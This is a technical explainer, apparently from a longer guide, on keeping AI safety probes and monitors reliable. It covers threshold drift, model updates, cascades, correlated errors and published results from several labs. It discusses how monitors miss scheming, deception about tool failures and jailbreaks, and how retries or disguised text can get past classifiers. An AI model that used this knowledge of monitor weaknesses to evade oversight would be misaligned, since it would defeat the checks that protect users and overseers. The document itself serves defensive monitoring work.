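false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ) ÷ σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. To flag 1 in 10,000, T must be 3.72 standard deviations above the mean. If every score then rises by half a standard deviation, T is only 3.22 standard deviations above the new mean, and the rate becomes 6.4 in 10,000.

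For monitor A on the invented service, false alarms would rise from 100,000 to about 640,000 a day, while accuracy per exchange would fall only from 99.99 to 99.94 percent. AUROC wouldn't change if the scores of harmful exchanges rose by the same amount as those of harmless ones, because every exchange would keep its rank.

| Original false-positive rate | After all scores rise by half a standard deviation | Increase |
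|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 2.5 times |
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.4 in 10,000 | 6.4 times |
| 1 in a million | 10.5 in a million | 10.5 times |

The same shift in the mean raises the error rate by a larger factor when the tested rate is lower, because the curve falls proportionally faster further from the mean. If the mean stays the same but the standard deviation grows by 10 percent, the rate at the 1 in 10,000 threshold rises to 3.6 times its tested value.

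A downward shift is easier to overlook because it reduces false alarms, which operators might welcome. If all scores fall by half a standard deviation, monitor A's false alarms fall to about 12,000 a day. But if harmful scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, recall also drops from 99 to 96.6 percent, and misses rise from 10 to 34 a day. Real scores never follow a normal distribution exactly, and the fit is often worst in the far tail, so these figures are only rough estimates.

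### Thresholds on new kinds of harmless text

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether jailbreak detectors keep the same false positive rate on a different source of prompts. They set thresholds to flag 5 percent of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied them to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. Across four language models, a linear probe flagged 12.4 to 19.8 percent of the prompts in one collection and 15.2 to 25.6 percent in another. The thresholds were based on only 200 prompts, so chance alone could have raised the rate to about 9 percent, but all eight results were higher.

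A threshold that raises no false alarms in calibration can still raise many on new kinds of input. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents that compares texts for similarity. In calibration, the guardrail flagged none of the 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model (7.8 percent) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9 percent). The zero-error bound of about 1.6 percent holds only if new replies come from the same population as the calibration replies.

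The rate can also rise or fall from one kind of text to another. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), 10 percent of a probe's scores exceeded its threshold on general text, compared with 3.8 percent on answers full of numbers and 12.7 percent on chat instructions.

Gao allowed for chance when setting thresholds for monitors of hijacked agents, but the false-alarm rates were still about twice the 10 percent limit. Each threshold was the fifth-highest score among 100 harmless calibration cases. If the test cases had come from the same population, that threshold would have kept the true false-alarm rate below 8.9 percent with 95 percent confidence. The activation monitor flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases (18.7 percent), and the text and combined monitors each flagged 15 (20.0 percent).

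Chance would produce 14 or more alarms only about 0.17 percent of the time, so the two sets of cases almost certainly differed. They contained different user tasks, although the agent and the type of attack were the same. The size of the overshoot is uncertain because there were only 75 cases, with a 95 percent interval of 10.6 to 29.3 percent for the activation monitor. The overshoot also depended on how many attempts made up a case. With five attempts instead of ten, and thresholds recalibrated to match, the text monitor flagged 12.1 percent and the combined monitor 10.6 percent.

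New conditions can make a probe worse at ranking positive cases above negative ones, and moving the threshold can't restore the old performance. Mahato and Ren trained a robot probe on camera images partly covered by a black rectangle, and it had an AUROC of 0.972 under that disturbance. When they instead shifted the image sideways or up and down, without retraining the probe, AUROC fell to 0.689 and the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.352 to 0.062.

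The test deliberately changed only the disturbance, whereas a robot in a new room would face many changes at once. The probe still did better than chance, which suggests it had learned to do more than recognise a black rectangle, though it may have been responding to general image quality. A third disturbance, a change in colour, caused no failures in 100 runs, so it couldn't test whether the probe detects failures.

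### When the model under the probe changes

A probe reads activations from one model, but companies keep updating their models. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, then applied the same probes to updated versions. The probes looked for harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information and signs that the model would refuse. Duan compared 12 kinds of update at up to six layers, for a total of 2,520 results.

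Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did little harm to the probes. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 0.8 to 3.3 percent of results, depending on the method. After fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, it fell that much in 43 to 54 percent of results. In 13.75 percent it ended below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable. Probes for personal information degraded most and probes for refusal least.

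Recall at a strict threshold often fell more than AUROC. For the high-stakes probes, the median fall over all updates was 0.014 in AUROC, but 11.7 percentage points in recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate. Recalibrating would not recover that recall, because the 1 percent rate was already measured on the updated model. The recall figure is imprecise, because each test had at most about 150 harmless cases, and 1 percent of that is one or two cases.

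When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, the new probes recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mostly kept the information and changed the direction that represented it. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to make probes less sensitive to this change by describing each activation relative to a fixed set of reference examples.

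Shire and Kim (2026) measured what happens to false alarms when the threshold also stays fixed, which Duan did not do. Their paper, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, covers 16 public model updates, two of them tested on two data sets, for a total of 18 comparisons. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless ones, and kept the probe and threshold fixed through the update. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven.

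| Mistral 7B update | False positives after update | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to instruction-following version | 15.1% | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Instruction-following version 0.1 to 0.2 | about 0.05% | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The second update halved recall and made the monitor raise fewer alerts, but AUROC barely changed. It moved by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons, so all of these probes would have passed Duan's criteria.

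If the scores were normal and only their mean had moved, the rise from 1 to 15 percent would correspond to a shift of 1.3 standard deviations. With a threshold set for a rate of 1 in 10,000, the same shift would multiply the rate by about 76. This is a pessimistic case for a running service, because most of the updates with large effects turned a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. Shire and Kim later chose nine updates, nearly all between versions that already followed instructions, and only three of these changed the rate by a factor of two or more. They also fed prompts to the models differently in the two groups of updates, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

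### Failures the monitor has never seen

All these thresholds were meant to limit false alarms. Even if harmless traffic hasn't changed, a monitor may still miss new kinds of failure because it gives them low scores. This is hard to test with commercial monitors, which have already seen most known kinds. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained its own monitors on about 85,000 labelled conversations that left out seven kinds of failure.

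These monitors are guard models, which are much larger than linear probes. One guard model with 9 billion parameters had the following results when its false-positive rate on familiar harmless conversations was 1 percent.

| Kind of failure | Recall |
|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 90.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% |
| Scheming | 37.1% |
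| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% |
| Lying about a failed or missing tool | 0.6% |
| Insecure program code | 0.0% |

A looser threshold helped only a little. The published averages below include the familiar failures. Excluding those failures lowers the average at a 1 percent false positive rate from 38.8 to 31.3 percent.

| Monitor | Average recall at 0.5% false positives | At 1% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
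| Guard model | 33.7% | 38.8% | 44.1% |
| Guard model plus a perplexity score | 36.0% | 43.1% | 48.2% |

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, here one trained on harmless conversations. The aim is to flag unusual text as well as text that looks harmful. On the hypothetical service, raising the false alarm rate from 0.5 to 2 percent would add 15 million false alarms a day and increase recall by about ten percentage points when the guard model is used alone.

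Feng and colleagues also tried a detector that measures how far a conversation's activations lie from those of harmless training conversations. Combined with the guard model, it raised average recall at 1 percent to 44.8 percent. But it flagged 98.4 percent of harmless conversations in Swahili, a language that was rare in the training data. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to its reference data cut this to 7.6 percent.

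Nobody has shown that probes would lose the same amounts of recall. A developer can test a particular probe the same way, by leaving one known kind of harm out of the training data and then measuring recall on it.

### Recalibrating on recent traffic

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that an evaluation should match the kind and length of the tasks in real use, and that developers need to keep checking after release because the match will never be perfect. A mismatch in length can lead to errors, as it did when the Gemini probes were given very long prompts. These checks cover ordinary use, and an error rate measured on ordinary inputs does not limit the rate on inputs chosen to cause errors.

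Recalibration on recent traffic detects changes in the probe's scores on harmless exchanges and corrects the threshold for them. If 1 in 10,000 harmless exchanges causes a false alarm, a sample of a million contains about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 percent. The developer should spread the sample over days or weeks so that it covers different users and times.

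If only one in a million exchanges is harmful, a developer can treat a sample of a million unlabelled exchanges as harmless, because it would contain about one harmful exchange. If one in 10,000 were harmful, the sample would contain about 100, and these could account for most of the top 100 scores. The new threshold would then be too high and the probe would miss many harmful exchanges, so reviewers would have to remove them from the sample before the developer set the threshold.

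Restoring the false-positive rate can also show that the earlier recall was overstated. When Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated the linear probe on about 1,000 real-user prompts, its false-positive rate returned to roughly 3 to 6 percent. Its average recall over 12 families of jailbreak fell from 95.4 to 70.5 percent on one model and from 76.5 to 40.3 percent on another.

### Breaking the results down by group

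An overall error rate can be low even when the monitor hardly works for one group, as with the toxicologists in the earlier example. If one exchange in 100,000 on the invented service were in Swahili and the monitor wrongly flagged 98.4 percent of them, they would add about 9,800 false alarms to monitor A's daily 100,000. The operator might mistake that increase for ordinary variation. If Swahili made up one exchange in 1,000, the 984,000 added alarms would be obvious. But an operator who then raised the threshold for everyone would lower recall on all traffic to fix a problem in one language.

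Useful ways to group exchanges include language, subject, customer, type of task and session length. To confirm a rate below 1 in 10,000 in each of 20 groups, a tester needs about 30,000 harmless exchanges per group with no alarms, or 600,000 in total. Large problems take far fewer exchanges to find. About 300 give a 95 percent chance of at least one alarm in a group whose false-positive rate is 1 percent, a hundred times the target. With hundreds of groups, a few will look bad by chance, so the tester should confirm each finding on a new sample.

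Recall should also be measured separately for each kind of harm. On Llama 2, the linear probe's recall averaged 70.5 percent, but it was only 0.2 percent on one family of jailbreaks, which add a misleading string of characters to a request. A few hundred examples of each kind are enough to reveal a gap that large.

### Auditing exchanges that raised no alarm

Reviewers have to read a random sample of the exchanges the monitor passed to find failures that nobody thought to include in the test set, because recalibration and group comparisons can't find them. If the monitor misses all insecure code and one exchange in 1,000 contains some, a sample of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one example.

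The same audit provides almost no information about failures that occur once in a million exchanges. Even if the monitor stopped working completely, reviewers would have to read about 3 million exchanges to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one miss.

Reviewers are more likely to find missed harmful exchanges if they read more of the exchanges that scored just below the threshold. Suppose recall on the invented service has fallen to 50 percent, so the monitor misses 500 harmful exchanges a day, and half of these are among the million highest-scoring exchanges it passed. A random sample of 12,000 from that million has a 95 percent chance of containing a miss. A random sample from all the exchanges it passed would need to include 6 million to have the same chance. But a disguise could give harmful text a score too low to be in the high-scoring group, so part of the audit should still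 sample evenly from all the exchanges the monitor passed.

### Retesting after each model update

The developer runs the same stored exchanges through the old and new models to see what an update has changed. Keeping the exchanges fixed separates the effect of the update from any change in what users ask. The developer needs harmless exchanges to check false alarms and labelled harmful ones to check recall.

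At a target of 1 in 10,000, a set of 100,000 harmless exchanges should produce about 10 false alarms. If the developer investigates whenever there are 16 or more, and errors are independent, the test has an 84 percent chance of detecting a doubled rate and a 5 percent chance of prompting a needless investigation. The number of harmful cases needed depends on the size of the drop in the detection rate. A hundred would be enough to notice the fall from 73.8 to 36.5 percent in the Mistral update. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 99 to 98 percent, the developer needs about 2,300 cases in each test if the two tests use separate cases, though reusing the same cases can reduce that number.

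Shire and Kim also tried a simpler check that estimates the false-positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of stored harmless scores, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution. Across many layers in their first group of updates, it detected 91.8 percent of cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89.8 percent of the others. A check based on AUROC detected 1.9 percent of the changed cases. They tested the simpler check at a 1 percent target, where the tail of the distribution matters less than at 1 in 10,000, so a developer with a stricter target should still count actual alarms.

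If only the threshold is wrong, resetting it is enough. Resetting it with 1,000 stored harmless prompts returned the average false-positive rate in that first group to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the 1 percent target. For a target of 1 in 10,000, the equivalent is 100,000 prompts.

If the ranking has deteriorated too, the developer can run unlabelled prompts through both models and use the activations to try to fit a conversion from the new form back to the old one. This repaired all 111 damaged probes in a test by Duan, who counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. The threshold may still be wrong after the repair. With one way of fitting the conversion, Shire and Kim found that the false-positive rate was too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 comparisons. The developer should therefore recalibrate the threshold and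 measure recall again.

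## Building a system that tolerates the probe's errors

Recalibration and retesting keep a probe's error rates close to their targets, but even a probe that meets them makes errors. Monitor A raises 100,000 false alarms a day on the invented service. If each alarm blocks an answer, 100,000 harmless requests a day get no reply. Most of the people affected would notice nothing if each alarm only sent the exchange to a better classifier.

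### A second check on the probe's alarms

A cascade is a system in which a cheap monitor checks everything and a costlier one checks only what the cheap one flags. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The probe scores every exchange.
2. If the score is at or below the threshold, the exchange goes ahead with no further check.
3. If the score is above the threshold, a second classifier, usually a separate language model, reads the exchange.
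4. The service acts on the alarm only if the second classifier also flags the exchange.

Suppose the invented service adds a second classifier that confirms 99 percent of monitor A's real alarms and clears 99 percent of its false ones. This classifier checks about 101,000 exchanges a day. About 980 of the 990 real alarms remain, along with 1,000 of the 100,000 false ones, so precision rises from 1 percent to nearly 50 percent. Misses rise from 10 to about 20 a day because the second classifier wrongly clears about 10 harmful exchanges.

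The second classifier can't recover the 10 cases that the probe missed, because it never receives them. The cascade's recall therefore can't exceed the probe's, however good the second classifier is. Cunningham and colleagues, who studied probes that use little compute, warn that this could help attackers if the probe is easier to fool than the stronger model behind it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the same trade-off in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Two text classifiers check the agent's actions before it carries them out. A quick filter leans towards blocking, and a slower check reasons about whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions, false alarms fell from 8.5 percent with the filter alone to 0.4 percent with both stages. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, misses rose from 6.6 to 17 percent. With so few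 cases, the true miss rate with both stages could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 percent. Misses also rose on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, from 1.8 to 5.7 percent.

A cascade is cheap because the second classifier rarely runs:

added computation = cost of the probe + share escalated × cost of the second classifier

In the illustrative figures from Cunningham and colleagues, the probe uses 0.1 percent as much computation as the main model, and a good text classifier uses 25 percent as much. Monitor A escalates only about one exchange in 10,000 to the classifier, so the total stays close to 0.1 percent of the main model's computation.

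The operator could use some of that saving to lower the probe's threshold. Suppose this raises the probe's recall to 99.9 percent and its false-positive rate to 1 percent.

| Per day on the invented service | Monitor A alone | Cascade, same threshold | Cascade, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges sent to the second classifier | none | 101,000 | 10 million |
| Real alarms | 990 | 980 | 989 |
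| False alarms | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Misses | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| Added computation | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.35% |

The lower threshold recovers most of the lost recall, but it also brings back the 100,000 false alarms. A false alarm from the probe uses only extra computation if the second classifier clears it. But the more false alarms the probe escalates, the larger the share the second classifier has to clear to keep the final number low. To get back to 1,000 a day, it would have to clear 99 percent of them. That may be easier than it sounds, because the extra exchanges have lower probe scores and many are probably plainly harmless.

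A cascade can also use a probe that is too weak to work alone. McKenzie and colleagues' probes missed more than half of high-stakes conversations at a 1 percent false-positive rate but caught far more at rates of 20 to 40 percent. At 20 percent, the invented service would send 200 million exchanges a day to the second classifier, which would increase the service's computation by about 5 percent.

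### When both stages make the same mistakes

It is tempting to multiply the error rates. If the probe flags 1 harmless exchange in 10,000 and the second classifier would flag 1 in 100, together they should flag 1 in a million. But this holds only if the two err independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that judge the same input. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ,

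chance that both err = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

They apply it to misses, but it works for false alarms too.

| Correlation between false alarms | False alarms left per day |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | about 11,000 |
| 0.05 | about 51,000 |
| 0.0995 (the highest possible here) | 100,000 |

A correlation of only 0.01 between the probe's false positives and the second classifier's leaves 11 times as many false alarms as independent errors would. At the highest possible correlation, the second classifier clears none of the probe's false alarms, even though it flags only 1 percent of harmless exchanges overall. Developers should therefore measure its false-positive rate on the exchanges that the probe wrongly flags, because ordinary traffic is a much easier test.

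In a cascade, a failure goes undetected if either stage misses it, so fewer get through when both stages miss the same ones. If the second classifier missed exactly the failures the probe had already missed, the total would stay at 10 a day. When both monitors instead check everything and either can raise the alarm, a failure goes undetected only if both miss it. Shared misses then let more failures through, and the false alarms of the two monitors add up.

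Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this second arrangement on 560 actions by AI agents that a monitor should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5 percent. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1 percent of the actions, but both missed 5.2 percent, a correlation of about 0.43. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4 percent. The rules and one of the judges both missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected from independent errors.

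A monitor's accuracy when used alone was a poor guide to how much it added to the others. Extra rules cut the rule set's miss rate to 10.0 percent but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Yang couldn't determine how much of the judges' overlap came from some actions being harder to judge, and estimates ranged from 32 to 62 percent. Nobody was trying to evade the monitors in these tests. On a set of actions unlike those the rules usually cover, the rules missed about half.

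Agreement between two monitors can't reveal mistakes they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that methods for estimating errors without labels usually assume the errors are independent, and that consistent shared errors produce no contradictions to detect. The developer needs labelled cases and a test of the assembled system. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran such a test on seven safeguards, two of them probes. They expected the whole stack to refuse 60 percent of harmless test prompts, based on separate measurements, but it refused 83 percent. Some safeguards alter the prompt, so the next one receives different text than it did when tested alone.

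### Anthropic's production cascade

The best-documented cascade with a probe is the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where Cunningham and colleagues describe a system for guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with weapons. A linear probe with smoothed scores monitors every exchange as the model writes. When its score passes a threshold, a text classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores, taken before the sigmoid:

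final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A low classifier score therefore doesn't always cancel out a high probe score. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, which might still be high enough for a refusal.

In the month-long trial, the probe sent 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage and the system refused 0.05 percent of all traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99 percent of what it received. That probably helped scientists most, because in earlier tests the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

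Cunningham and colleagues give a reason why a probe and a text classifier work well together. They compared monitors on exchanges from red-teamers, people paid to look for weaknesses. The probe's scores were less correlated with those of the Haiku-based classifier than the scores of two text classifiers were with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the probe and the classifier make independent errors. The correlation measures how similarly the monitors rank all the attempts, so they could still miss the same ones, and a lower correlation can still be well above zero. The team also chose the weights for these comparisons on the test data, although equal weights did nearly as well.

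The table compares the system with three earlier ones. The last column gives a 95 percent interval calculated from the counts, assuming that attempts are independent. A serious vulnerability here means a strategy that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computation relative to the oldest | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Interval per million attempts |
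|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 10 to 32 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 2.9 to 21 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.1 to 28 |

The probe clearly saves computation. In the cascade of two text classifiers, the first stage had to read all the traffic and used about 77 percent of the computation, whereas the probe does that job with almost none.

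The evidence for better protection is much weaker. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate in the table, but its interval overlaps all the others. Red-teamers would have had about a 12 percent chance of finding at most one vulnerability in that many attempts if the new system were no better than the oldest one, and about a 48 percent chance if it were only as good as the cascade of two text classifiers. The real uncertainty is larger because attempts by the same person are related. Anthropic also changed the guarded model, half of the questions and the rewards between some of the campaigns. The figure of one in 198,000 measures how often red-teamers found a working strategy. It is not a miss rate, because someone who has a working strategy can use it repeatedly.

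The 0.05 percent refusal rate needs the same care, because it counts justified refusals along with false alarms. If one exchange in a million were harmful, at most 1 refusal in 500 could be justified, and the refusal rate would be almost the same as the false-positive rate. If one in 5,000 were harmful, up to 40 percent of refusals could be justified. Only a review of the refused exchanges could show how many were. The refusal rate also doesn't measure recall, and two of the earlier systems refused less.

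### Gemini's cascade and the price of each error

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for their probe's score. A prompt that scores below the lower threshold passes, and one that scores above the upper threshold triggers an alarm. Only prompts that score in between go to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for classification. This cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone when about 8 percent of prompts went to Flash, although an appendix gives the share at that setting as nearer 3 percent.

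Using both monitors can work better than using the stronger one alone because they make different errors. Flash wrongly flagged 14.09 percent of short, legitimate security questions, about twice the selected probe's rate, but it missed half as many attacks that developed over several turns as the probe did. In Anthropic's earlier experiments, too, a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its second stage alone. Cunningham and colleagues think the first stage removed many exchanges that the second would have wrongly flagged, but few that it would have correctly flagged.

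The error bars for the Gemini systems overlap, so their order is uncertain. The bars also measure different things. The probe's bars cover how much the result would change if the team trained another 100 versions and picked the best, while Flash's cover only the uncertainty from the test set's limited size. The safer reading is that the cascade matches Flash at a small fraction of its cost, which would still be useful.

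Which cases to escalate also depends on how common failures are in the traffic. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases closest to the median probe score to a language model and averaged the two scores. This worked well on test sets where half the cases were high-stakes, because the median fell between the two groups. On a service where failures are rare, the exchanges near the median are ordinary and harmless, such as requests for recipes or homework help. An operator who copied the rule would send those to the language model and leave the highest-scoring exchanges unchecked.

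Kramár and colleagues set thresholds by weighting each kind of error according to how much they wanted to avoid it. False positives on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, and misses have a weight of 5. False positives on security questions that resemble attacks have a weight of only 2, because the team accepted occasional false alarms for people asking about security.

These weights seem to treat a false alarm as ten times worse than a miss, but they apply to rates, and the rates cover very different numbers of exchanges. With base rate π, the implied cost of one miss, measured in false alarms on ordinary prompts, is

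cost of one miss ÷ cost of one false alarm = (5 ÷ 50) × (1 − π) ÷ π

On the invented service, the weights make one miss count as much as about 100,000 false alarms. If one exchange in 1,000 were harmful, the same weights would make a miss count as much as about 100. For the fraudulent payments in the earlier example, where a miss cost $500 and a false alarm $1, the weights would have to be 1 on the miss rate and 2,000 on the false alarm rate. An operator who uses another company's weights also adopts that company's base rate, probably without noticing.

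### Matching the response to the errors

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the service does next. The limits below are invented, but they illustrate how widely the tolerable false alarm rate can vary within one service that handles a billion exchanges a day.

| Response | Cost of one false alarm | Tolerable false alarms a day | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the exchange | storage and some loss of privacy | 10 million (1%) | the harm is small, or a pattern matters more than one case |
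| Human review afterwards | two minutes of a reviewer's time | 2,000 (2 in a million) | the service can still reverse the harm |
| Pause until someone confirms | a short delay | 1 million (0.1%) | the harm begins only when an action goes ahead |
| Block the answer | a lost answer | 100,000 (0.01%) | the harm is immediate or permanent |

How much a miss matters also depends on the response. A probe used for logging can miss most of a fraudster's payments if it catches enough of them to identify the account, but one used for blocking has to catch the one exchange that does the damage. The same probe can trigger several of these responses, with a low threshold for logging and a higher one for blocking.

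Human review has the tightest limit in the table because people are slow. At 200 cases per reviewer per day, monitor A's 101,000 alarms would need about 500 reviewers, and the 1,980 alarms left by the cascade would need 10. Reviewers also stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands one by one. The researchers replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. 13.6 percent rejected it, and the rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

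Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised detection only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, because they caught just 6 of the 116 commands it missed. Professional reviewers might do much better, since the company ran the study to support its own product and the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake. But the decline over a session is what Axelsson expected of people who face mostly false alarms. It is a good reason to give reviewers the cascade's alarms, half of which are real, instead of the probe's.

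Some pauses can be resolved without a person. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 200 checked actions would have a 55 percent chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. Ending the session after every block would make long tasks impractical, whereas a retry takes little extra work.

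Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get past the classifier. If the classifier had an independent 17 percent chance of missing each attempt, an agent that tried the same kind of dangerous action three times would have a 43 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic therefore limits retries. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over, or the run ends if nobody is there.

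Another mild response is to let a weaker model answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, some requests that its cybersecurity classifiers flag may go to the older Opus 4.8. The user then gets a somewhat worse answer if the alarm was false, and no more help than the older model can give if it was correct. Billing can also reflect the error rate. Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before any output, but only in the categories where it finds the fewest false positives.

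### Failures too grave for a probe

None of these responses helps when the monitor misses a failure. In the hypothetical service, the cascade raises misses from 3,650 to about 7,300 a year. If one miss in 100,000 ended in catastrophe, as in the earlier example, a catastrophe would happen every 14 years on average instead of every 27.

The operator could instead run both monitors on everything and act when either raises an alarm. If each monitor missed 1 percent of harmful exchanges, independently of the other, only about 37 a year would get past both, or one catastrophe in about 2,700 years. If their misses had a correlation of just 0.1, about 400 a year would get past both, or one catastrophe in 250 years. To show that the true figure is close to 37, a tester would need to run about 30,000 independent harmful exchanges and find none that both monitors missed. If the second classifier flagged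 1 percent of harmless traffic, the system would also raise about 10 million false alarms a day.

McKenzie and colleagues call it risky to rely on a single probe for critical safety decisions. This is hardest to justify when one miss could do permanent, large-scale harm and the operator can't collect enough harmful cases to show that the probe has the required recall. The service then needs a hard limit, like the earlier $500 cap on an agent's payments. Similarly, an agent without the password to a production database can't delete it, whatever the probe's score.

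Some limits fall between a monitor and a hard restriction. Claude Code's classifier, for example, is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to outsiders, even if the user asks. This removes a common source of error, because in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The classifier still has to detect these actions. Anthropic continues to recommend that users themselves review the agent's actions when it makes important changes to live systems.

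Dangerous knowledge is harder to restrict, because there is no password to withhold. One option is to block a whole subject. Anthropic blocks a large share of biology questions to its Fable models, including much of virology and toxicology, and may pass them to a less capable model. Recognising that a question is about virology should be easier than recognising that the person asking means harm, so a broad block should miss less. But the block still depends on a classifier that can make mistakes, and its false alarms affect biologists, whom Anthropic advises not to use these models for professional research. A stricter option is to withhold the model from the public. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic chose the broad classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release.
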